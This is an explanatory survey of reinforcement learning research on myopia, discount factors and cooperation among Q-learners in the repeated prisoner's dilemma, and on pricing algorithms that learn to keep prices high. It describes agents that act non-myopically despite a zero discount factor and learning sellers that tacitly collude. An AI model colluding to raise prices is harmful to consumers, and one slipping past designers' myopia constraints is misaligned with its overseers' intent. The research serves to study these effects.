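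Myopia also differs from training in separate episodes. An episode is a stretch of experience that training treats as complete, such as one game of chess. *Defining Myopia* (Demski, 2019) points out that an agent trained in episodes can still plan across all the steps of an episode. Its actions can't affect later episodes, so it has no reason to prepare for them. A myopic agent, by contrast, ignores later rewards that its actions do affect. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes dividing experience into episodes as an assumption about which rewards belong to which actions.

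This matters for MONA because its PPO version trains on each step of a run as a separate episode. The steps are still connected, since a box in front of the camera is still there at the next step.

*Partial Agency*, another of Demski's essays, explains why this usually works. Suppose a network gives a slightly worse answer now to make the next question easier. Training penalizes the parts of the network that gave the worse answer. When the next answer scores well, training strengthens the parts that produced it, which may be different. Training therefore penalizes the preparation more than it rewards it, and the behavior tends to disappear. It can survive if the same parts of the network produce both answers.

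An agent might also cooperate with itself across time steps. Suppose it can give up 0.5 at each step to gain 1 at the next. If it always does so, it gains 0.5 per step on average, but a myopic agent should refuse because the benefit comes later. Demski warns that an agent might instead reason that its earlier decisions were probably like its present one, and so give up the 0.5. It would then not behave myopically, even though it counts only the current step's reward in each decision.

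Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested almost exactly this situation. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't observe. The table gives its reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current reward by 0.5 and reduces the reward at the next step by 1, so cooperation is optimal only if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0 the agent should always defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE did.

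The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates. It trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but in large populations the agents often ended up cooperating. Selection favours cooperators because an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. More frequent selection made cooperation more likely. Agents ended up cooperating even with selection after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too.

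Designers who compare versions of an agent by their long-term results also select in this way. Agent57's bandit algorithm, for example, chose among policies by their total score. Copying whole agents is a stronger form of selection than choosing a learning rate, so the effect may be weaker when training doesn't copy whole agents. Still, setting γ = 0 in the learning rule doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour if another part of the training rewards foresight.

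Plain Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes cooperated without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although defecting would earn more at every step. It took a random action on 10% of steps, so while its estimate for cooperating is higher, about 5% of its moves are defections. These earn about 0.45 on average, and the estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, the agent switches to defection. Most of its defections now follow other defections and earn about −0.45, so the estimate soon falls and the agent switches back.

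If the agent could observe its previous move, it would compare the two actions within one row of the table and find that defection always earns more. Hidden information and the way the agent learns therefore change the final behaviour of a lone agent. A researcher who sets γ to 0, for example in an experiment with pricing algorithms, can't assume that any remaining cooperation requires foresight.

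Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to another agent. In most settings, swapping brought cooperation close to its level without selection, but with ten agents and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in their simulation of a news site. A program predicted which articles users would click on, and the articles it placed at the top changed users' interests and their loyalty to the site. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further.

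## Two learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, an agent played against its own previous move, and cooperation was optimal for any γ above 0.5. With two separate players, the threshold also depends on how the other player reacts to a defection. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other.

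### How patient a player must be

The harshest reaction is a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against it, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−γ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

γ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2

At a discount factor of γ = 0.4, defecting is worth more than cooperating (5.67 versus 5), but at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth more (7.5 versus 6.5). Garrido-Merchán warns that if agents defect at 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6, the experiment has measured the threshold at which cooperating becomes worth more, not a property of the learning algorithm.

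Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, so a learner must be more patient for cooperation to be worthwhile. The best way to exploit it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The discounted total is 5/(1−γ²), which is more than steady cooperation earns if γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, for example, alternating earns 7.81 and steady cooperation earns 7.5.

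Pavlov cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. Suppose two Pavlov players have been cooperating and one of them defects. The defector gets 5. In the next round both defect, because their last moves differed, and each gets 1. Now their moves match again, so they return to cooperation. The defector has earned 5 and 1 where cooperation would have brought 3 and 3. Cooperation is better only if 3 + 3γ > 5 + γ, which means

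γ > (5−3)/(3−1) = 1

With these payoffs, Pavlov is not stable at any discount factor below 1. A player who defects gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in the next, when both players defect, but discounting makes the later loss count for less.

The result is different with other payoffs. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) uses a version in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3.6 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player gains only 0.2 by defecting alone and loses 1.6 when both defect.

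| Other player's strategy | Threshold with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Threshold with payoffs 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Pavlov | none below 1 | 0.125 |

With the milder payoffs, even a player with γ = 0.125, whose effective horizon is little more than one round, has reason to cooperate.

### The folk theorem

Many other pairs of strategies are stable too. The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in this form in 1986, applies to players who see every move and share a source of random numbers. It covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing the game's four outcomes, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. For each such pair, if γ is close enough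 to 1, some equilibrium produces exactly those payoffs, and neither player would gain by deviating after any history of play.

Both players can average 3 in equilibrium, but one can also average 4.3 while the other averages 1.01. We therefore learn almost nothing about how two agents behave from knowing that they reached an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium they will reach, or whether a learning algorithm will find one.

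It also assumes that players can react to the past. Players without memory can only repeat an equilibrium of the single-round game, which here is mutual defection. Memory and the discount factor γ determine which outcomes can last, and the learning algorithm determines which of these the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the cooperation rate in such an experiment reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as their learning algorithm.

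### The policies a Q-learner can keep

Bertrand and colleagues studied this selection to find out whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement. They reduced the problem to Q-learning in self-play, where a single table of estimates controls both players. The state is the pair of moves from the previous round, with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

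When the learner's table of estimates changes, its opponent also changes. Bertrand and colleagues therefore look for policies that reproduce themselves. After the estimates have settled in play against a copy of such a policy, the policy still takes the action with the higher estimate in every state. With one round of memory and little exploration, only three policies that treat the players alike have this property. The accompanying table uses the milder payoffs.

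| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | at every γ |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | γ above 0.11 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | γ above 0.125 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | never |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | never |

A Q-learner playing against tit-for-tat will not learn tit-for-tat itself at any discount factor. The opponent copies the player's last move, so it will cooperate both after CC and after CD, where the player cooperated and the opponent defected. The two states therefore offer the same rewards and lead to the same next states, so their estimates must be equal. The Q-learner will then choose the same action in both, while tit-for-tat requires cooperation after CC and defection after CD. This is consistent with the threshold of 2/3 that Garrido-Merchán calculated for play from the first round,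 because two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating never reach CD. A learner that explores will reach it.

Grim trigger and Pavlov both support cooperation, but exploration disrupts grim trigger far more. Let ε be the probability that a player takes the action with the lower estimate. One exploratory defection sends two grim-trigger players into mutual defection, which they escape only if both cooperate in the same round. At ε = 0.01, they cooperate with each other in only 0.5% of rounds over the long run. Two Pavlov players recover after one round of mutual defection and cooperate in 96% of rounds at the same ε.

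### From defection to Pavlov

Two copies of a learner can start out always defecting and still end up playing Pavlov. The following example uses the milder payoffs with γ = 0.6, α = 0.1 and no exploration. The round before the start was DD.

| After round | DD: cooperate | DD: defect | CC: cooperate | CC: defect | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.60 | 7.00 | 7.50 | always defect |
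| 12 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 7.00 | 7.50 | lose-shift |
| 20 | 6.67 | 5.98 | 7.00 | 6.94 | Pavlov |
| several hundred | 6.78 | 5.98 | 9.00 | 6.94 | Pavlov |

At first both players defect in every round. Permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1−0.6) = 5, so the estimate for defecting after DD falls from 6.60 towards 5. After 12 rounds it drops below the estimate for cooperating, which hasn't changed because neither player has cooperated. Both players then cooperate after DD. They still defect after CC, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This is the lose-shift policy. Under it, the estimate for defecting after CC falls towards 6.5, and in round 20 it drops below 7.00, the estimate for cooperating. From then on both players cooperate after CC, and the estimate for doing so rises to 3.6/(1−0.6) = 9.

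The path to Pavlov depends on optimistic initial values, meaning estimates higher than what the actions turn out to earn. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a learner takes this path under a few conditions. At γ = 0.6, the estimate for cooperating after DD must start between 5 and 6.5. The estimate for cooperating after CC must start between 6.5 and 9, and above the estimate for defecting after DD. A learner that starts out always defecting and valuing cooperation at zero never leaves mutual defection.

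To get suitable values, they suggest first training the table on random play, which gives 7.05 for cooperating and 7.25 for defecting in every state. The value of cooperating after DD is then above the limit of 6.5, but the learner in this example would still reach Pavlov after nine rounds. The conditions are therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary.

Without exploration, the proof is of little use for understanding the dilemma itself. Both players use the same table and start from a state that looks the same to each, so they always make the same move, and neither ever earns the 3.8 for defecting alone. The learner in effect chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is an easy choice. The same thing would happen with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pavlov isn't stable with those payoffs, but the learner would never find out that it could gain by defecting alone.

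Exploration makes the players' moves differ. Bertrand and colleagues proved that if α and ε are small enough, the learner still reaches Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. To prove this, they counted the exploratory moves. Each one shifts an estimate by at most α times the range of the rewards, divided by 1−γ, which is 0.5 in the example above. If exploration is rare enough, there are too few of these moves to stop the learner from reaching one of the two policies. The theorem doesn't cover how long the players keep a cooperative policy once they reach it.

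At γ = 0.6, they ran each combination of α and ε 100 times for 2,000 rounds, starting from optimistic values. Most runs with small α and ε led to cooperation, but none did at ε = 0.2. They say this is because so much exploration makes Pavlov unstable. By their equations, however, Pavlov is still barely stable at ε = 0.2. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 0.76 more than defecting if nobody explores. This advantage shrinks to 0.12 at ε = 0.2 and disappears only at about 0.26, but random fluctuations in the estimates can easily exceed such a small advantage.

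They also replaced the table with a small neural network and raised γ to 0.8. The network first played against a random opponent and then against itself, while exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In the five runs they show, it went from always defecting to Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps. Unlike the learners in the proof, it began to cooperate after CD before it did so after DD and CC. This suggests that learners can reach Pavlov from more starting points than the theorem covers, though five runs of one network are limited evidence.

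### Cooperation that ends after two million rounds

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, describe learners whose cooperation looks just as stable but doesn't last. Their two Q-learners have separate estimates, play for 5, 3, 1 and 0, and remember nothing about earlier rounds. Each has only two estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting, and cooperates with probability

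1/(1 + e^(Q(D)−Q(C)))

This rule is Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1. An agent with equal estimates for the two actions picks each action half the time, and it picks the action with the lower estimate less often as the gap between the estimates grows.

For agents without memory, no discount factor γ makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting. Both actions lead to the same next state, so the discounted future adds the same amount to the estimated value of each. If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating. The agents' behaviour and estimates are consistent at only one point, which is the same for every γ. At that point, each agent cooperates 22.7% of the time, purely through exploration.

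In one run with γ = 0.8, the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Within a few hundred rounds both were cooperating almost always, and they continued to do so for about two million rounds. Then cooperation broke down, and eventually it rose and fell in a cycle that never settled.

The delay is long because a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it takes. During steady cooperation, Q(C) approaches 3/(1−0.8) = 15. Defecting once would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so the agent should defect. But if Q(D) is still at 3, the agent defects with probability e⁻¹², or about six times in a million rounds. Each of these defections raises Q(D) by only 0.14, so the agent keeps cooperating, and a researcher who stopped after a million rounds would probably conclude that it had learned to cooperate.

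The long cooperative phase did not occur when Goll and colleagues started the estimates higher, at around 25, the most that any policy could earn. Both actions then earn less than the agent expects, so it keeps trying both and its estimates become accurate. Optimistic initial values therefore keep these learners from cooperating, although they lead the learners of Bertrand and colleagues to cooperate.

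The discount factor affects whether the agents ever settle. In the approximate model that Goll and colleagues derive, they eventually reach the 22.7% point if γ is below about 0.75. Above that, they circle around it forever unless they start with identical policies. They cycle because their value estimates lag behind the correct values. Suppose agent 2 almost always defects and agent 1 cooperates 27% of the time. The correct values for agent 2 are then 10.4 for defecting and 9.1 for cooperating, which are close enough that it would cooperate fairly often if its estimates matched them. But it rarely cooperates, so its estimate for cooperating takes a long time to rise to 9.1. Once it does, agent 2 cooperates more, which makes defecting more profitable for agent 1. Agent 1 defects most of the time, so its estimate for defecting rises quickly while its estimate for cooperating falls behind,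 and the two agents have swapped roles.

A higher γ makes the lag worse because the estimates cover more future rewards. If the other player's behaviour changes the expected reward by 1 per round, the correct estimates change by 1 at γ = 0 and by 5 at γ = 0.8. In a variant where agents update both estimates every time, γ drops out of the equations and the agents settle within a few hundred rounds. For a single agent, γ was the parameter most likely to change what is optimal, but here it affects only how the agents learn, not which action is best.

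### Which assumptions separate the two results

| | Bertrand and colleagues | Goll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | one table for both players | separate for each player |
| Memory | the previous round | none |
| Gain from defecting alone | 0.2 | 2 |
| Exploration | same rate in every state | rarer as the gap between estimates grows |
| Cooperation | a stable policy exists | temporary |

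Memory is the most important difference. A player without memory can't punish a defection, so the other player loses nothing by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found that Q-learners without memory never have an equilibrium in which they value cooperation more than defection. At some payoffs and exploration rates, they can stay around a point where the two estimates are equal and cooperate part of the time. The Q-learner of Krueger and colleagues that kept switching between cooperation and defection at γ = 0 was in a similar position.

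The proof depends on self-play with a shared table, but learners can also cooperate with separate tables. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave two Q-learners separate tables, initial estimates near zero and a memory of one round. With a low learning rate and a high γ, both came to play much like Pavlov and cooperated most of the time. Otherwise the agents grew tolerant of each other's defections, cooperation became unstable, and both ended up always defecting. Bertrand and colleagues also mention simulations in which separate learners kept changing strategies but played Pavlov most often.

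The payoffs could still decide the outcome. If Goll and colleagues had given their agents a memory of one round and kept the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Pavlov would not have been stable. Grim trigger would have been the only cooperative policy left among the three, and exploration destroys cooperation between grim-trigger players. Neither paper changes these assumptions one at a time, so neither shows how much each assumption contributes.

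### Patience helps against a fixed opponent but not always against a learner

The thresholds suggest that a higher γ should bring more cooperation. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that it did against a fixed opponent but brought less cooperation when the opponent was also learning. They used the payoffs 5, 4, −2 and −3 and gave each learner a memory of one round. Each pairing played 50 games of 1,000 rounds, with learning rates and discount factors of 0.1 or 0.9. The table shows how often both players cooperated when the learning rate was 0.9.

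| Pairing | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning against tit-for-tat | 18–25% | 93% |
| Q-learning against Pavlov | 18–25% | 91% |
| Two Q-learners | 69% | 41% |
| Two Sarsa learners | 66% | 48% |

With these payoffs, the threshold for γ is 1/7 against grim trigger or tit-for-tat and 1/6 against Pavlov. A learner with γ = 0.1 is below both thresholds, so exploiting a fixed opponent that plays any of these strategies is optimal. Yet two learners with γ = 0.1 cooperated more than two with a higher γ.

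The learning rate probably explains this. At α = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, an estimate is little more than the last reward the action brought in that state. The learner therefore tends to repeat mutual cooperation, which gives 4, and to try something else after mutual defection, which gives −2. The learning rule itself then behaves somewhat like win-stay, lose-shift, although no policy of that kind is stable at this discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the estimates also include the agent's predictions of future rewards, which are unreliable while the other player is changing.

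These results cover only the first 1,000 rounds, and none of the pairings in the lower half of the table had converged. Slow learners need many more rounds to converge, which may also explain why a low learning rate led to more mutual defection here but to cooperation in the work of Ding and colleagues.

Vassiliades and colleagues got the most cooperation by changing the rewards. They replaced the learners' internal payoffs with 3.81, 1.76, −44.82 and −46.32, values found by an evolutionary search. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection now gives such a low reward that all the thresholds fall to about 0.04. Two Q-learners with these rewards cooperated 97% of the time at γ = 0.1 and 94% at γ = 0.9. Cooperation was now an equilibrium at both discount factors, and the learners could find it.

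### What eligibility traces can add

A trace can carry the loss from a later punishment back to the defection that caused it. Suppose a Sarsa learner without memory plays against tit-for-tat for 5, 3, 1 and 0 and cooperates almost always. Defecting gains it 2 in the present round and loses it 3 in the next, when tit-for-tat defects in return. With λ = 0 the learner misses this loss, because it values the next round the same whatever it has just done. A trace passes the next round's error back with weight γλ, so the learner prefers to cooperate if

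3γλ > 2

At λ = 1 this gives γ > 2/3, the threshold for tit-for-tat. At γ = 0.9, λ must be above 0.74. λ matters here, as in Pendrith and McGarity's examples, because the learner can't see part of the past that affects its rewards. A learner that remembers its own last move can tell whether tit-for-tat is about to defect, so it can learn to cooperate even when λ = 0.

The calculation assumes an opponent that reacts to the learner's moves. If the other player has no memory either, its next move doesn't depend on the learner's current one, so an eligibility trace adds only noise.

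Few experiments test this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Masuda and Ohtsuki, 2009) showed that TD learners with only two internal states learn to cooperate with players who retaliate, and to defect against players who always cooperate or always defect. In the paper's simulations, two learners with four states could establish mutual cooperation if their learning rates were small enough. These results are evidence that memory and slow learning matter, but they don't isolate the effect of λ.

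An earlier study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites (1996) varied how many past rounds the learners saw, whether they stored their estimates in a table or a neural network, and how long they explored. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Strategy for the Double-Game Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gao, 2012) reports that all of these learners had difficulty against other learners, and that those with longer histories, tables and longer exploration did best. Gao's own program used Sarsa with traces and won a tournament in a variant of the game where players also earn a social reward for cooperating. Its λ was 0.8 throughout, so the win doesn't show whether the traces helped.

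In a second set of experiments, Vassiliades and colleagues varied the length of a trace in networks of simulated spiking neurons. Longer traces led to more cooperation. But these traces recorded the recent activity of neurons and synapses, and each round of the game lasted 500 milliseconds of simulated time, so the result may reflect how well the networks learned within a round rather than how they assigned credit between rounds. No published experiment seems to have varied λ alone in this game with two ordinary Q-learning or Sarsa agents.

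## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it would hardly apply to programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating. Economists have therefore studied whether learning programs do this, and whether they do it by punishing price cuts. Punishment only deters a seller that gives weight to later profits, so much of the debate concerns the discount factor γ.

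### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs set prices for two similar products, each of which costs 1 to supply. Both choose their prices at the same time. At prices p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

q₁ = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1)

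The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The first seller's reward is its profit, (p₁ − 1)q₁.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (the Nash equilibrium of a single period) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 (the monopoly price) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| The first cuts to 1.66, the second stays at 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

If each seller responds to a price cut by charging 1.47 forever, as in grim trigger, the monopoly price is stable when γ is at least (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set γ to 0.95, far above this threshold.

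Each program chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and stores both prices from the previous period, so it has 225 states and 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state. The estimates start at the average return against a rival that picks its prices at random. The programs also pick prices at random at first, then less and less often. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price is about 2% after a million periods. Training ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the tested range, this took 850,000 periods on average.

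The profit gain measures where profits fell between the competitive level of 0.223 (0%) and the monopoly level of 0.337 (100%). It was between 70% and 90% for all the learning rates and exploration schedules tested, and averaged 85% over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### The forced price cut

Prices could stay high because each seller has learned that a price cut brings retaliation, or because neither has learned that a cut would raise its profit. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in each trained pair to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their learned policies again.

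Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. If one cuts its price to 1.60, it earns 0.355 in that period. In the next period, its rival lowers its price by about 13%, to 1.54, and the first seller keeps its price low too. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250. The first seller therefore gains 0.032 from the cut, then loses 0.073 one period later and more while prices recover. In most cases the recovery took five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the cut lowered the seller's discounted profit, typically by 3% to 4%.

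This is a longer version of what two Pavlov players do after a defection. Grim trigger never appeared, because exploration disrupts it, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions on the estimates under which Q-learning firms that have stopped exploring follow grim trigger.

After a small price cut, both sellers went below the reduced price before they returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues take this as another argument that the sellers had learned a threat. They consider the pattern natural if the sellers were punishing the cut, but hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back after a disturbance.

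### Less patient sellers

If a threat of punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when sellers care less about the future. In the main experiment, the profit gain declined smoothly from 85% at γ = 0.95 to 16% at γ = 0.35. A gain of 16% is close to full competition, because sellers can choose from only 15 prices and gain about 12% even when both charge the lowest available price above the competitive one. Sellers without memory, which can't punish each other, also priced almost competitively. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the patient sellers with memory must have learned something more sophisticated.

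Two details fit this reading less well. The decline began well before γ reached the threshold of 0.4, and the profit gain rose again slightly below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues suggest that γ also changes how quickly the programs learn. A seller that earns a steady profit π has an estimate of about π/(1−γ), and each update adds απ, which is a fraction α(1−γ) of that estimate. With α = 0.15, this fraction is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0975 at γ = 0.35, so the latest profit has 13 times as much weight in the impatient seller's estimates. Lowering γ therefore both weakens the threat and makes learning less steady, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

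### High prices without patience or memory

In an earlier experiment, published in 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak let Q-learning firms choose how much to produce. According to Calvano and colleagues, the firms limited output, which raised prices. They limited it even more when they were myopic and had no memory, conditions that made threats of punishment impossible.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, studied the pricing version with γ = 0 and no memory. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and the two share them if their prices are equal. Customers will pay up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10, while competition should push the price to just above 2. The sellers choose from 100 prices. Their initial estimates of what each price earns are random numbers between 10 and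 20, although no price can earn more than 8. These high estimates lead the sellers to try many prices and are the only source of exploration.

In 100 runs with ordinary Q-learning, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. The researchers then changed only the update rule, so that after each period the sellers calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updated all their estimates. With this change, every run ended at 2.13, after about 105 periods instead of 4,600.

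A seller that shares the market at 8.34 earns 3.17. Cutting its price by one step to 8.24 would earn it 6.24. But it may have tried 8.24 early in training, when its rival happened to be cheaper, and earned nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifteen such periods lower its estimate for 8.24 from 15 to 3.09. Since this is below 3.17, the seller has no reason to try 8.24 again, and it never finds out that the cut would now raise its profit.

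### Estimates that go wrong together

Random exploration should eventually correct such a mistake, but it may not when both sellers are learning. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, using a market with only two prices. The table shows a seller's profit.

| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Charge 0.5** | 1.25 | 0.625 |

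The low price always earns more than the high one, whatever the other seller charges. Suppose two sellers with γ = 0 have been charging 2, so both estimate the value of that price at 1. One of them then tries 0.5 while exploring, earns more, and switches. The other earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. Once both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall towards that value. Their estimates for the high price stay near 1, because they are based almost entirely on periods when both sellers charged 2. Both sellers therefore go back to 2, and the cycle starts again.

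Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers explore independently, but their estimates move together because each seller's profit depends on both prices. The coupling doesn't occur if each seller updates its estimates for both prices in every period. While both charge 2, each seller sees that charging 0.5 would have earned 1.25, and switches. Once both charge 0.5, each sees that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so neither switches back. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners who update all their actions at the same speed learn the dominant action, provided every player keeps trying every action.

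Their result for the prisoner's dilemma shows that patience matters little to this mechanism. The players have no memory and face the milder payoffs from the previous section (3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8). If they start with the same estimates and learn in very small steps, cooperation can last as long as they choose at random in fewer than two thirds of the rounds. This threshold depends on the payoffs but not on γ. If they choose at random in only a tenth of the rounds, the formula implies that, once they have settled into cooperation, they prefer it about 99% of the time, again at any γ. Whether they settle into cooperation or defection depends on their initial estimates.

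Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with programs that operate batteries in an electricity market. The programs quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could be the cause.

Errors in Q-learners' value estimates can keep prices high in markets where no threat could work. The same errors could also produce high prices at γ = 0.95, so high prices at that discount factor are weak evidence of a threat.

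### Setting γ to zero

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a threat keeps prices high, prices should fall when γ is 0. They should also stay high if one seller switches to its best response to the other's policy, because undercutting would not be profitable. If prices are high because the sellers have missed a profitable chance to undercut, prices may stay high when γ is 0, and a seller that switches to its best response will undercut.

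Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, ran the first test in a market with identical products, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. They compared two ways of exploring. The method from their earlier experiment starts with neutral estimates and tries random prices less and less often. The method used by Asker and colleagues starts with very high estimates and never tries random prices.

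| Sellers | Random exploration | High initial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | lowest price above cost | well above cost |
| One period of memory, γ near 0 | competitive | high |
| One period of memory, high γ | over 80% of monopoly profit | high |

With random exploration, prices are high only when the sellers have both memory and patience. When a price cut was forced, sellers trained with random exploration and a high γ punished it, while sellers with high initial estimates and no memory or patience did not. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from a learning setting that determines whether γ matters.

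It may not settle the matter for programs in real use. When Asker and colleagues added random exploration to their high initial estimates, prices fell only partly. Building in the rule that a higher price never sells more units lowered prices much further. Asker and colleagues also tested sellers that had memory and a positive γ and updated all their estimates in every period. Prices stayed above the competitive level but were clearly lower than with ordinary Q-learning. So when sellers are patient, high prices can come partly from missed opportunities and partly from the threat of lower profits later.

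A high γ also doesn't guarantee that punishment appears. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) kept γ at 0.95 and studied sellers that don't all change their prices at the same time. The learned policies had a punishment structure in some settings but not in others.

### Finding the best response

The second test requires calculating how well a seller could do against its partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market of the 2020 experiment and then switched off learning. With one seller's policy fixed, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process with 225 states, so the researchers could calculate its best policy exactly.

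They first confirmed the earlier findings. In 1,013 pairs, the rival lowered its price after a forced cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of those pairs. But the best policy against the same partner earned on average 17.5% more than the learned one. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one pair.

Calvano and colleagues had found that sellers in about half of their runs played best responses at the prices they reached, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the two results measure different things. The earlier check tests whether a seller gains by changing one price and then returning to its learned policy, under which it takes part in the price war. A seller following the best policy can keep deviating and plan for the rival's reaction. For example, if a rival always returns to a high price within a few periods, a seller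 may profit by undercutting it each time.

Part of the 17.5% gain comes from shorter training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs for a fixed two million periods and restarted them from random prices every 10,000. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but with that gain they were still far from an equilibrium. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, also found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

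Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one seller to raise its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, just as it does after an undercut. This alone doesn't rule out a threat, since grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed price, as Calvano and colleagues had already pointed out. The return to high prices is weak evidence too. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so the sellers would have returned after any disturbance. The dip after a small cut doesn't prove much either, because with 225 separate table entries, prices can follow any path back.

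In another test, 77% of the sellers undercut a grim-trigger opponent within four periods, although the opponent would have kept its price high as long as they did. This shows that the sellers had no general understanding of punishment. It is weaker evidence about how they treat their own partners, since none of them had trained against such an opponent.

The learned reaction therefore makes a single price cut unprofitable but doesn't deter a seller that can plan several cuts. Prices stay high because the sellers don't find such a plan, although the γ = 0 test shows that high prices also depend on patience. No experiment has yet applied both tests to the same sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept γ at 0.95 throughout. Their calculation also assumes that the partner never adapts, but a partner that was still learning might respond to repeated undercutting with lower prices.

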